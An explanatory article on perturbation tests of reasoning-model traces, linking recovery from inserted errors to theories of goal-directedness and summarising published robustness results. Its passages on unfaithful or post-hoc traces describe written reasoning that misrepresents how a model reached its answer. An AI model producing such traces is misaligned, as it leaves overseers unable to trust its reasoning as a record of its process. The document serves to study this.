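# Measuring goal-directedness in reasoning traces through perturbation and recovery tests

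## What is a perturbation test on a reasoning trace?

In a perturbation test on a reasoning trace, researchers change part of the text a language model wrote while solving a problem, let the model continue from the changed text, and record the answer it reaches. They have used these tests mainly to find out how well models handle mistakes and whether the reasoning trace affects the answer. The results are also relevant to goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on reaching a particular outcome.

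### Reasoning models and prefilling

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, is a language model trained to write at length before answering. It restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes abandons the approach and starts again. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and has a marker at each end. Ordinary chat models also write traces when a user asks them to work step by step, and some of the earlier experiments used those.

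Prefilling means placing text in the model's output as if the model had written it, then letting the model continue. *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, a guide for programmers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives a simple example. A user asks for a sorting program, and the programmer starts the model's reply with the opening line of a Python code block. The model continues from that line, so it writes code.

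Experimenters do the same thing inside the trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, set this out formally. In an ordinary run a question q leads to a trace c and an answer a:

q → (c, a)

In a prefilled run the experimenter supplies a passage e at the start of the trace, and the model produces the rest:

(q, e) → (c̃, ã)

The complete trace is then e followed by the continuation c̃, and ã is the new answer. The question normally stays above the trace, so the model can still use it.

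Nothing in this arrangement labels e as foreign. The model computes its next token from the text in front of it, whoever wrote that text. It might still pick up on odd phrasing and infer that someone had tampered with the trace, but this seems to be rare. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models did no better than chance at flagging edits when the instructions gave no warning of them. (Recognising that somebody has edited a trace is a different matter from spotting that a step in it is false.)

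### The procedure, on one puzzle

Take a puzzle that von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, use to illustrate their method. A two-digit number becomes a three-digit number when someone writes a 5 in front of it, and the new number is 12 less than nine times the original. What is the original number? A short trace that solves it might read:

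> Let N be the two-digit number.
>
> Writing a 5 in front of it adds 500, so the new number is 500 + N.
>
> This is 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12.
>
> So 512 = 8N, and N = 64.

The answer checks out, since 9 × 64 − 12 = 564. Real traces are longer and a good deal more hesitant.

The experimenter first collects a trace like this one, that the model wrote itself and that ends in the right answer. If the model could not solve the puzzle before the edit, we could not attribute its failure afterward to the edit. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model in their study had solved.

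Next comes the choice of a point in the trace. Von Recum and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and locate a step by the share of the trace's characters that lie at or before its end. If the steps have lengths |R₁|, …, |Rₙ|, then step i sits at

tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|).

In the trace above, the step with the equation ends at about 0.85. Fixing positions this way lets experimenters compare early and late disturbances across traces of very different lengths.

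Suppose the experimenter edits the third step by changing the sign, so that it reads 500 + N = 9N + 12. (This false step is an illustration and does not come from the study.) Anyone who continues from there gets 488 = 8N, so N = 61.

The experimenter then discards everything after the edit. If the last line stayed, the model could simply copy "N = 64" from it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, cut the rest for a related reason, to give the model full freedom to adjust its response after the error. The model now receives the question, the two correct steps and the false one, and continues from there.

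The last step is to score the continuations. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so one continuation may end at 64 and the next at 61. Von Recum and colleagues therefore draw eight continuations from each edited trace and count the number k that reach the correct answer. They apply three standards: at least one success (k ≥ 1), a majority (k ≥ 5) and all of them (k = 8). If six continuations reach 64, the trace passes the first two standards and fails the third. Yee and colleagues instead turn off the randomness, take one continuation per edited trace, and rely on a large number of problems.

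### Four ways it can end

After the false step, the continuation can follow any of four patterns. The wording in the table is invented, but a scorer has to be ready for all four.

| Outcome | How the trace might go on after "500 + N = 9N + 12" | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit recovery | "Wait, 12 less means subtracting. It should be 9N − 12, so 8N = 512." | 64 |
| Silent recovery | "So 8N = 488 and N = 61." The answer after the trace then gives a different number. | 64 |
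| Following the error | "So 8N = 488 and N = 61." | 61 |
| Derailment | "But 500 + N is also 9N − 12. Then −12 = 12, so no such number exists." | None |

Recovery means reaching the original target after a perturbation that would have led elsewhere if followed. In explicit recovery, the model says in the continued trace that something was wrong and repairs it. It may do this immediately, or only after working all the way to 61, checking it, and finding that 9 × 61 − 12 is 537, not 561. Von Recum and colleagues give a real example from a 14-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. They planted a made-up fact about multiples of nine in the trace for this same puzzle. The model began its continuation with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to what the puzzle stated.

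In silent recovery, the text never acknowledges the error. The table shows the starkest form, where the trace ends with the wrong number but the answer below it is right. This occurs in an example from Phan and colleagues, where a planted 3 + 4 = 6 leads the trace of a word problem to $20, but the model then gives the correct answer, $18. In a milder form, the recovery happens within the trace. The false equation stays uncorrected, but the next line reads "so 512 = 8N", as if the sign had been right.

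The boundary between explicit and silent recovery depends on how a study classifies its runs. Yee and colleagues divide recovery into "faithful" and "unfaithful". In the body of their paper, recovery is faithful when the model explicitly identifies the error, but their appendix also includes cases where the model redoes the calculation, or states the right value directly after the error, without mentioning a mistake. Phan and colleagues sort runs by whether the trace's conclusion and the final answer are each correct, so a trace that returns to 64 without comment is grouped with one that includes an explicit correction. Rates of "silent" recovery from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

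"Faithful" also has two definitions. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace represents the process that produced the answer, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use it in this sense in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Yee and colleagues instead define it as whether the text gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. A trace can meet their standard and still misrepresent what went on inside the model. If the model had settled on 64 before writing a word, the four-line derivation above would still be a good argument for 64, but the answer would not have depended on it. Reasoning written after the model has already settled on its answer is called post-hoc reasoning.

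### Other edits, and what makes an error usable

An inserted error is the edit that matters most for the study of recovery, because it gives the model something to recover from. It is meant to reveal whether the answer depends on the altered step and whether the model can repair the damage. Three other edits are common:

- Truncation cuts the trace short, say after "the new number is 500 + N", and in its usual form the experimenter asks for the answer on the spot. It is meant to reveal whether the answer was already settled before the remaining steps.
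- Paraphrase rewords the trace and keeps its content. It is meant to reveal whether the particular wording, apart from what it means, affects the result.
- Irrelevant text, such as a paragraph from an encyclopaedia, is meant to reveal whether the model can set a distraction aside and return to the problem.

A good paraphrase of a correct trace still leads to 64 if followed, so a model that answers 64 afterwards has been stable but has not recovered from anything. Similarly, an inserted error tests recovery only if following it would change the answer. If the experimenter had changed a step's number from 3 to 4, a model would answer 64 whether it noticed the mistake, overlooked it or ignored the trace entirely. For this reason, Yee and colleagues checked their altered traces by hand and discarded those where the error did not affect the final answer.

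These checks matter because asking for a wrong step does not guarantee getting one. Von Recum and colleagues had another language model write their false steps, with instructions to make them plausible and wrong. Their printed example for the "5 in front" puzzle states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original number, which is true. A model that follows this step arrives at the correct answer, 64, and scoring that as recovery would be a mistake. One example does not show how many of the other steps had the same problem.

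The error must also change the answer the experimenter scores, which is a slightly stronger requirement. Lanham and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, when a planted mistake led to a value that was not on the list, the model often picked the nearest option. If the puzzle were in that format, with 24, 64 and 90 as the choices, a model that had followed the error to 61 might well select 64.

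Errors also differ in how many clues they leave. The sign change leads to 61, a two-digit number that looks wrong only to someone who checks it against the puzzle. The false fact that von Recum and colleagues planted was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. Following it gives 9N = 490 + N, hence N = 61.25, which is not a whole number, so a model that missed the falsehood on first reading could still notice a problem at the end. Recovery rates for these two kinds of error would therefore measure slightly different things.

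### Who can run the test

To run a perturbation test, the experimenter must be able to read the trace and write into it. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and supply any text. DeepSeek also allows this on its own servers. Its *Chat Completions API* reference page lists a beta feature that accepts a chain of thought from the user for the model to continue.

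The leading closed models restrict access to their traces. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the tokens of the trace are not visible through the company's programming interface. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for its Claude models, users can get a summary of the trace but never the raw text. They must send the encrypted original back unaltered when they continue an exchange that uses tools, and they cannot prefill a reply on any model from Claude 4.6 on. At least part of the motive is commercial. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes recent restrictions on editing the conversation around a trace as a defence against distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's output without permission.

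Outside researchers therefore run these tests mostly on open-weight models. Yee and colleagues could still test GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus because those models wrote their step-by-step reasoning in the ordinary reply, where an outsider could edit it. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, tested one of Anthropic's own models. But there is little published evidence on the strongest current reasoning models, which Napa and colleagues suspect are the most likely to detect an edit.

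### One result, three readings

Suppose an inserted false step would have led to 61, but the model still answers 64. Von Recum and colleagues call this robustness, because the model coped with the disturbance. Lanham and colleagues infer that the model may have ignored the trace, in which case the written steps are a poor guide to how it reached its answer. The return to 64 could also be a sign that the model was pursuing a goal, since a system pursuing a particular outcome should get back on track after a disturbance.

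Both accounts predict an answer of 64, but they disagree about whether the false step influenced the model at all. On the third reading, pursuing a goal means that the step pushed the model towards 61 and something brought it back. If the model was ignoring its trace, the step had no effect and there was nothing to recover from.

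## Why would recovery from a disturbance be a sign of a goal?

The idea that recovery is a sign of a goal long predates language models and grew out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that narrow the gap between their current state and some other state.

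### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as heading for some final condition. They conceded that this definition was vague and used examples to explain it. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition to reach. A gun's owner can use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right, because finding the target is part of how it operates.

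A torpedo that homes in on a ship works by negative feedback, which means that how far it is off target controls how it steers. If it points to the left of the ship, the rudder turns it to the right, and the turn eases off as the error shrinks. The torpedo needs no extra machinery to recover from a disturbance. It corrects for a current in the same way as it corrects for a poor launch, because the mechanism responds only to the remaining error.

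A system can have a goal and still fail a test of recovery. If the torpedo swings too far one way, feedback may swing it even further the other way, until it misses the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They also described purposeful acts that involve no correction along the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before any signal from the frog could alter it.

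Philosophers of biology then tried to say what torpedoes, organisms and people have in common. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the line from Sommerhoff, who in 1950 required a system to modify its behaviour in order to reach its target, through Braithwaite, who in 1953 proposed movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances, to Ernest Nagel, who combined two properties:

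- Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after being pushed off it. The noise of passing whales draws the torpedo away, and when the whales have gone it turns back towards the ship.
- Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from many different starting points. The torpedo reaches the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west.

Inserting an error into a reasoning trace tests persistence. To test plasticity, an experimenter would start the model from many different openings to the same problem. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. The disturbance in both tests has to meet this definition.

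### Two measures and a correction for chance

Most of this literature treated goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. Lee and McShea wanted to measure degrees of it, so they gave each property a formula. For persistence, they count the moves an entity makes in some region and ask what share of them bring it closer to the goal:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number that reduce the distance to the goal, and R is the share that would reduce it if the entity moved at random. Subtracting R corrects for chance. Something that drifts back and forth along a line will move towards the goal half the time, so G/N = 0.5 is no sign of a goal, and with R = 0.5, P is 0. With the same R, P is 0.5 if 75 of 100 moves reduce the distance, and 1 if all of them do.

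R depends on the surroundings. A bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the middle will tend to move inwards whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks the other directions. If every available move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and the formula is undefined, because the entity would move towards the goal whether it was seeking it or drifting.

For plasticity, Lee and McShea compare the length of the path an entity takes with its starting distance from the goal. They plot one against the other over many runs, find the slope S of the best-fitting line, and take

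Q = 1/S.

An entity that heads straight for its goal travels one extra centimetre for each extra centimetre of starting distance, so S and Q are both 1. If it travels two extra centimetres for each extra centimetre of starting distance, Q is 0.5.

One test of the measures used *E. coli* bacteria in a channel along which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily. Over most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04, meaning roughly 52 of every 100 half-second moves went toward the higher concentration. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another further up the channel. A slight bias can therefore carry an entity a long way if it makes enough moves.

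The second subject was a person who slid one finger along the lines of a grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was highest close to the source, where the subject could feel the warmth. Between one and two grid units away, 89 of 136 moves brought the finger closer. Random movement would have done so about 38% of the time, so persistence was 0.44. Plasticity was only 0.176 because the paths were long and winding.

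The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the opposite. Lee and McShea take this as evidence that the two properties are partly independent. They do not compare the species directly, because the set-ups were too different. They also suspect that the person's persistence scores are somewhat too high, because the subject could see the edges of the plate and tended to search away from them. This works better than moving randomly, even with no heat to follow, and they did not account for it in their value of R. The same problem will arise when setting a baseline for anything that can reason about where the goal is likely to be.

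Both examples involve movement in physical space, but Lee and McShea say that the measures work in any state space, the set of conditions a system can be in. A heating system moves the temperature of a house through a space of temperatures. When a person solves a problem in their head, their thoughts move through a space that the problem defines. Lee and McShea admit that it is not obvious how to define such a space, and suggest that people might report their thoughts as they go. A reasoning trace looks much like such a report, although its accuracy is in dispute.

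Lee and McShea warn that their measures cannot decide whether a system has a goal. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed, and they offer no threshold above which a system qualifies. The experimenter also has to know where the goal is before counting anything. If a language model scored high on persistence, we would know that it tends to return to a certain answer, but we would need a separate argument that reaching the answer was its goal.

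### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl shows why that argument is needed. If you push the ball up the side, it rolls back to the bottom, and it ends up there wherever on the rim you release it. The ball is persistent and plastic, but few people would say it is trying to get to the bottom.

Nagel responded by requiring that a goal-directed system have independent parts that are coordinated. Tugby, in *Teleology*, explains this condition with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the flow of steam to keep an engine at a steady speed. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. Speed and arm position are therefore independent, and the speed stays steady only because an engineer has linked them. The ball has no independent parts to coordinate, because the laws of motion fix both its displacement and the force that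 restores it. The condition excludes the ball, though Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds it somewhat obscure.

The biologist Ernst Mayr instead looked for a built-in program. According to *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), he called a process "teleonomic" if such a program controls it, as DNA was supposed to control the growth of an embryo. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end state through natural law alone, as a falling rock or a cooling piece of iron does. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. He also argued that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha rejects this second argument because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one.

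Mayr's view requires part of the program to encode the end state. A language model is literally a computer program, but that alone does not meet the requirement, because software computes the next token whether or not the model recovers. Applying either Mayr's answer or Nagel's therefore requires examining the model's internals, which an edit to the text does not reveal.

There is also a way to answer the objection while looking only at behaviour, which is to accept that the ball is a very weak case of the same thing. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, takes this route. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies. Now add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone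 builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, whereas the robot lifts it over. Both systems reach the same target, but the second copes with a far wider range of disturbances. (Billiard balls do not qualify at all: move one during play and they come to rest somewhere else.)

If recovery is a sign of a goal, recovering from many kinds of disturbance is stronger evidence than recovering often from one kind. A model that corrects flipped signs might have learned only to check signs. If it also recovers from false facts, missing steps and misleading suggestions, and reaches the same answer each time, a narrow habit becomes a less likely explanation.

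Flint's other main example is the closest of all to editing a trace. A short program computes the square root of two by keeping a running estimate x and repeatedly adjusting it to make (x² − 2)² smaller:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

The estimate starts at 1, rises to 1.004 after the first adjustment, and keeps climbing towards 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next adjustment gives 2.916 and the estimate comes back down. The program may need more steps, but it ends with the same result. In most other software, overwriting a variable would do nothing, crash the program, or produce a wrong answer.

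The program recovers from only some values, though Flint writes as if it would recover from any. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles on −1.414, and if they set it to 0, it stays there because the adjustment is also 0. The basin is limited even in this simple case, so a claim that a system recovers means little without a description of the disturbances it recovers from.

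### Goals that are never reached

Nagel's two properties concern successful behaviour, but much goal-directed behaviour fails. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and no signal from either object could have corrected their course. Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty for feedback theories in 1959. He also described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole, an example that Tugby discusses. Since no mouse appears, nothing in the cat's behaviour shows whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

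The obvious repair is to define a system's goal by what it would have done in other circumstances, but the two do not always match. On this definition, the cat's goal was a mouse because the cat would have chased one if it had come out. Tugby gives the example of a dog that paws at the door of a cave to get out. If someone opened the door and it was freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay, although its goal until then had been to leave. We could add "provided the dog's goal did not change", but then the definition of a goal would contain the word "goal".

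Other theorists say that the system must contain a representation of the goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial represents a temperature. This would explain how a system can pursue something that does not exist. But the dial may represent a temperature only to the person who reads it.

If a model fails to recover from an error in its reasoning trace, that does not prove it has no goal, because it may lack the skill to find the error. Persistence, as Lee and McShea define it, does not separate skill from pursuit of a goal, though other measures of goal-directedness try to. Testing only on problems the model can already solve removes part of this difficulty, but finding someone else's mistake takes a different skill from solving the problem.

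Scheffler's worry about the cat also applies when the model succeeds. In the puzzle about writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, a return to 64 fits the goal of satisfying the puzzle's conditions, but it fits equally well with the goal of giving whatever answer a marker would accept, or of defending a number the model had already settled on. All three goals lead to 64, so we can't distinguish them from this result alone.

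### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more demandingly, as a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if those actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit does, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

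Their main illustration is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose that the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will choose left. A mouse that goes right out of habit will not. When the ice was less slippery, nobody could have told these two mice apart by watching them.

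The usual perturbation test alters one line of one trace without changing the puzzle or the effect of giving an answer. To test something closer to the definition, we could tell a model that had been writing 64 that the answer form adds 1 to whatever number it receives, and check whether it now writes 63. Knowing that the model recovers from a false step would not let us predict the result.

It is also uncertain how the definition applies to a trained model. Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning (training by reward) as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. A language model's parameters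 are also fixed after training. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we can easily tell them about a change in plain language, and a user can do the same with a language model. If the model then acts on that information, it has adapted without any change to its parameters.

The definition also has a technical weakness. It relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables that govern them, such as the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on how someone draws the diagram.

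### From paths to traces

None of these accounts was written with reasoning traces in mind, but the torpedo's terms carry over fairly well.

| | Torpedo | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and heading | The question and all the text so far |
| Goal | The target ship | The correct answer, 64 |
| Push | Noise from passing whales | The false step, 500 + N = 9N + 12 |
| Chance baseline | How often random movement would bring it closer | How often a run would end at 64 with nothing drawing it there |
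| Cost of recovery | Extra distance | Extra text |

A model's state is easier to control than an animal's in any experiment. An experimenter can give a model the same question and the same partial trace as often as they like, whereas nobody can put a person back into exactly the state they were in halfway through a problem. Apart from the random choice of tokens, the model will compute the same thing each time.

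Distance is harder to measure in a reasoning trace. A torpedo's distance from a ship can be measured in metres, but there is no comparable unit for how far "so 8N = 488" is from 64. The experimenter could instead use the odds of success, by stopping after each line, sampling a number of continuations, and recording the share that reach 64. A line would count as a move towards the goal if the share rises after it, and P could then be computed much as it was for the bacteria. This would take a lot of compute, since every line needs its own batch of continuations. Scoring only where each continuation ends takes much less compute, but it measures whether the model recovered and not how.

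Extra length is a drawback in a reasoning trace, as a detour is for a torpedo. After the correct equation, the example trace needed one more line to reach 64. After the false one, a model might work all the way to 61 before it checks the result, finds the fault and solves again, reaching 64 by a path several times as long. The extra text takes computing time, and if the model's output is limited, a long detour may leave it with no answer at all. Two models that recover equally often can therefore differ a good deal in how efficiently they recover. The distinction between rate and efficiency of recovery is roughly the one between persistence and plasticity.

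The choice of which runs to include can bias this measurement. Lee and McShea could calculate plasticity only for bacteria that reached the finish line while the camera was running, so slow ones were more likely to be excluded. Similarly, if an experimenter averages the length of only the successful continuations, the longest detours may be missing because they ended in failure.

### A chance-corrected recovery score

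The correction for chance also carries over. Consider this score, which is an illustration and not a published metric:

recovery score = (perturbed success − chance) / (unperturbed success − chance)

Suppose a model answers four-option questions, so that guessing succeeds 0.25 of the time. It gets 0.95 of them right when left alone and 0.80 after an inserted error. The score is

(0.80 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79.

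The model has kept about 79% of its advantage over guessing. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 would give 0.84, but by that method a model that the error had reduced to pure guessing would score 0.26 instead of zero. If unperturbed success were perfect, the formula would have the same form as Lee and McShea's P.

When the model is weak, the denominator is small, so small changes in perturbed success move the score a lot. If unperturbed success is 0.30 and guessing would give 0.25, the denominator is 0.05, and a change of two percentage points in perturbed success moves the score by 0.4. The score is therefore only useful for problems that the model solves reliably.

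The choice of baseline is a more serious problem, because a model that follows an error is not guessing. If the false step leads to one of the wrong options, a model that always follows it will never be right, and its score will be (0 − 0.25) / 0.70, or about −0.36. Lee and McShea treat negative persistence as noise, but here a negative score would mean that the error pulled the model away from the answer. If the false step instead leads to a number that is not among the options, a model that follows the error and then picks the nearest option may land on the correct one, which would raise its score without any recovery. A better baseline would be the success rate of a model that accepts the false step and reasons correctly from there, which the experimenter can work out for each problem in advance.

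Even with the right baseline, a score of 1 doesn't show that the false step affected the model. Flint's program does go off course, because overwriting the estimate changes every step that follows. An experimenter could test whether a model does too by cutting the trace off immediately after the false step and asking for an answer. Suppose accuracy at that point in an unedited trace is 0.85. If accuracy drops to 0.40 after the false step and the full continuations still reach 0.80, the model went off course and came back. If it stays at 0.85, there is no sign that the step affected the model, and a high score would give no evidence of persistence.

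## How often do models still reach the right answer after their reasoning is disturbed?

Published results range from almost complete recovery to a loss of more than 90% of a model's usual accuracy. A reasoning model usually still reaches the right answer when researchers change one step in its own trace for a problem it has already solved. It often fails when they begin the trace with a long stretch of reasoning that is wrong or about another question.

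### One disturbance in the model's own trace

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved every problem. They allowed at most 20 mathematics problems with the same answer, to keep models from doing well by guessing common numbers.

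The experimenters made seven kinds of edit, each at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the trace. They drew eight continuations from every edited trace, or about 2.9 million across all the models and problems. One edit adds a false next step, another adds a false mathematical fact, and a third adds a correct step written by a different model. The other four scatter random characters through a step, replace a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, replace a step with the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic, or paraphrase the whole trace so far. When an edit required newly written text, the experimenters used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to write it.

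Most of the models came close to a perfect score on most edits in all three subjects by the majority standard, which requires at least five of the eight continuations to be right. Results were similar under the stricter and looser standards. The table below uses a finer measure, the percentage of all continuations that reached the right answer, for four of the models on the mathematics problems. In each cell, the first number is for an edit 10% of the way through the trace and the second is for an edit at 90%.

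| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1 / 96.2 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 99.4 / 98.9 |
| False step | 81.6 / 93.3 | 98.8 / 99.7 | 99.3 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 98.7 |
| False fact | 82.9 / 93.7 | 99.0 / 99.7 | 99.3 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 98.3 |
| Random characters | 80.2 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 98.5 / 97.8 |
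| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 / 83.1 | 98.0 / 99.1 | 93.2 / 95.7 | 84.7 / 76.5 |
| Unrelated opening | 82.5 / 87.4 | 91.8 / 98.8 | 48.7 / 80.4 | 96.6 / 87.7 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | 79.1 / 94.5 | 81.3 / 96.9 | 99.5 / 99.7 | 99.1 / 99.1 |

Larger models generally recovered more often, though not after every kind of edit. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst on most edits. It is one of two R1-Distill models in the table, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. EXAONE-Deep-32B, from the Korean company LG, hardly ever failed after a false step but failed more than half the time after an early unrelated opening. QwQ-32B did worse than the smallest model when the Wikipedia paragraph came late.

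These exceptions matter because recovery from many kinds of disturbance is better evidence of a goal than frequent recovery from one kind. EXAONE-Deep-32B has a near-perfect score for getting past false mathematical steps but is poor at ignoring a change of subject, so the first score is a poor guide to the range of disturbances it can cope with.

### How much of the loss comes from the error

For most models, early edits did more damage than late ones. The results for the correct step suggest that this is partly because an early cut leaves the model with more of the problem to solve, and so more chances to make its own mistakes. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer in 85.1% of continuations after a correct step at the 10% point, against 96.2% after one at the 90% point. Early errors may also have more of the trace in which to spread, but that wouldn't explain this gap, because neither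 case introduced an error.

Replacing the correct step with a false one lowered this model's accuracy by a further 3.5 percentage points at the 10% point and 2.9 at the 90% point. The error itself therefore had about the same effect early and late in the reasoning.

Accuracy after a correct step is the closest these results come to an undisturbed baseline. It is a better standard than 100%, because a model that has solved a problem once may not solve it again. On the science problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right in only 79.8% of continuations after an early correct step, although it had solved all of those problems before. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, did slightly better on the mathematics problems after an early false step (93.8%) than after a correct one (91.9%), so false steps do not explain its failures.

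These gaps may also be too small, because at least one of the "false" steps, the one printed for the "5 in front" puzzle, was true.

### Repeated errors and borrowed traces

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five false steps into traces for the logic problems, starting at the 30% point, and let the model write one paragraph between false steps. This tests persistence better than a single false step does, because the model has to recover repeatedly.

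EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B were right 99.8% of the time after one false step and 99.1% after five. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% to 84.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Most of that drop, 11.4 points, came with the second false step, and only 1.6 points came with the fifth. Some of the problems may have been easy enough for this model to get right however often the experimenters interfered.

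In another experiment, one model wrote the trace and a different model continued it after an edit at the 30% point. The table gives the percentage of edited traces that met the majority standard.

| Model that continued the trace | Trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Trace by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
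| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered almost as often from the smallest model's traces as from its own, and the smallest model gained less than two points when it continued traces QwQ-32B had started. If a good start were enough to guide a run to the answer, the smallest model should have gained much more. This pattern would fit a model that pursues the answer, but also one that is good enough at logic to solve the problem again from the question.

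### Doubt, "Wait" and the cost of a detour

When they read the edited traces, von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "Wait, no" soon after the edit. To measure this, they had a language model check each of the next 20 sentences for any indication that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences contained such an indication. This share rose after every kind of edit except paraphrase, most after nonsense, distractions and falsehoods, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

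Expressions of doubt were only slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer than in those that did not. Doubt may help a model recover, but a trace can contain a lot of it and still not reach the right answer.

A more direct test is to add the doubt by hand, by appending the word "Wait" to each edit on the logic problems. Averaged over the models, this raised majority robustness by less than one percentage point after a false step, wherever the step came. After an unrelated opening, it added 20.5 percentage points when the edit came 10% of the way through the reasoning and 6.7 when it came 90% of the way through. Most of the models already recovered from nearly all the false steps, so there was little room for improvement. False steps may also be harder to recover from, because the model must work out which step was false rather than just look at the question again.

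A bare expression of doubt can help models recover from real mistakes too. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) took failed attempts by two Qwen3 models, cut them at various points and added a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Some continuations then reached the correct answer, although the phrase gave no hint of where the mistake was. This happened less often when the cut came later or the problem was harder.

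Recovery also takes extra text. Von Recum and colleagues report that a false step made traces between 41% and 68% longer on average across the nine models, depending on where it was inserted. Phi-4-reasoning-plus accounts for most of this increase, since its traces became about five times as long after either a false step or a correct one. The other eight models got past a false step with fairly little extra text, about 16% on average, compared with 23% after a false fact and 6% after a correct step. A Wikipedia paragraph caused a much larger increase, about 180%, and made the smallest model's traces more than seven times as long.

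### Why did rewording do more harm than a false step?

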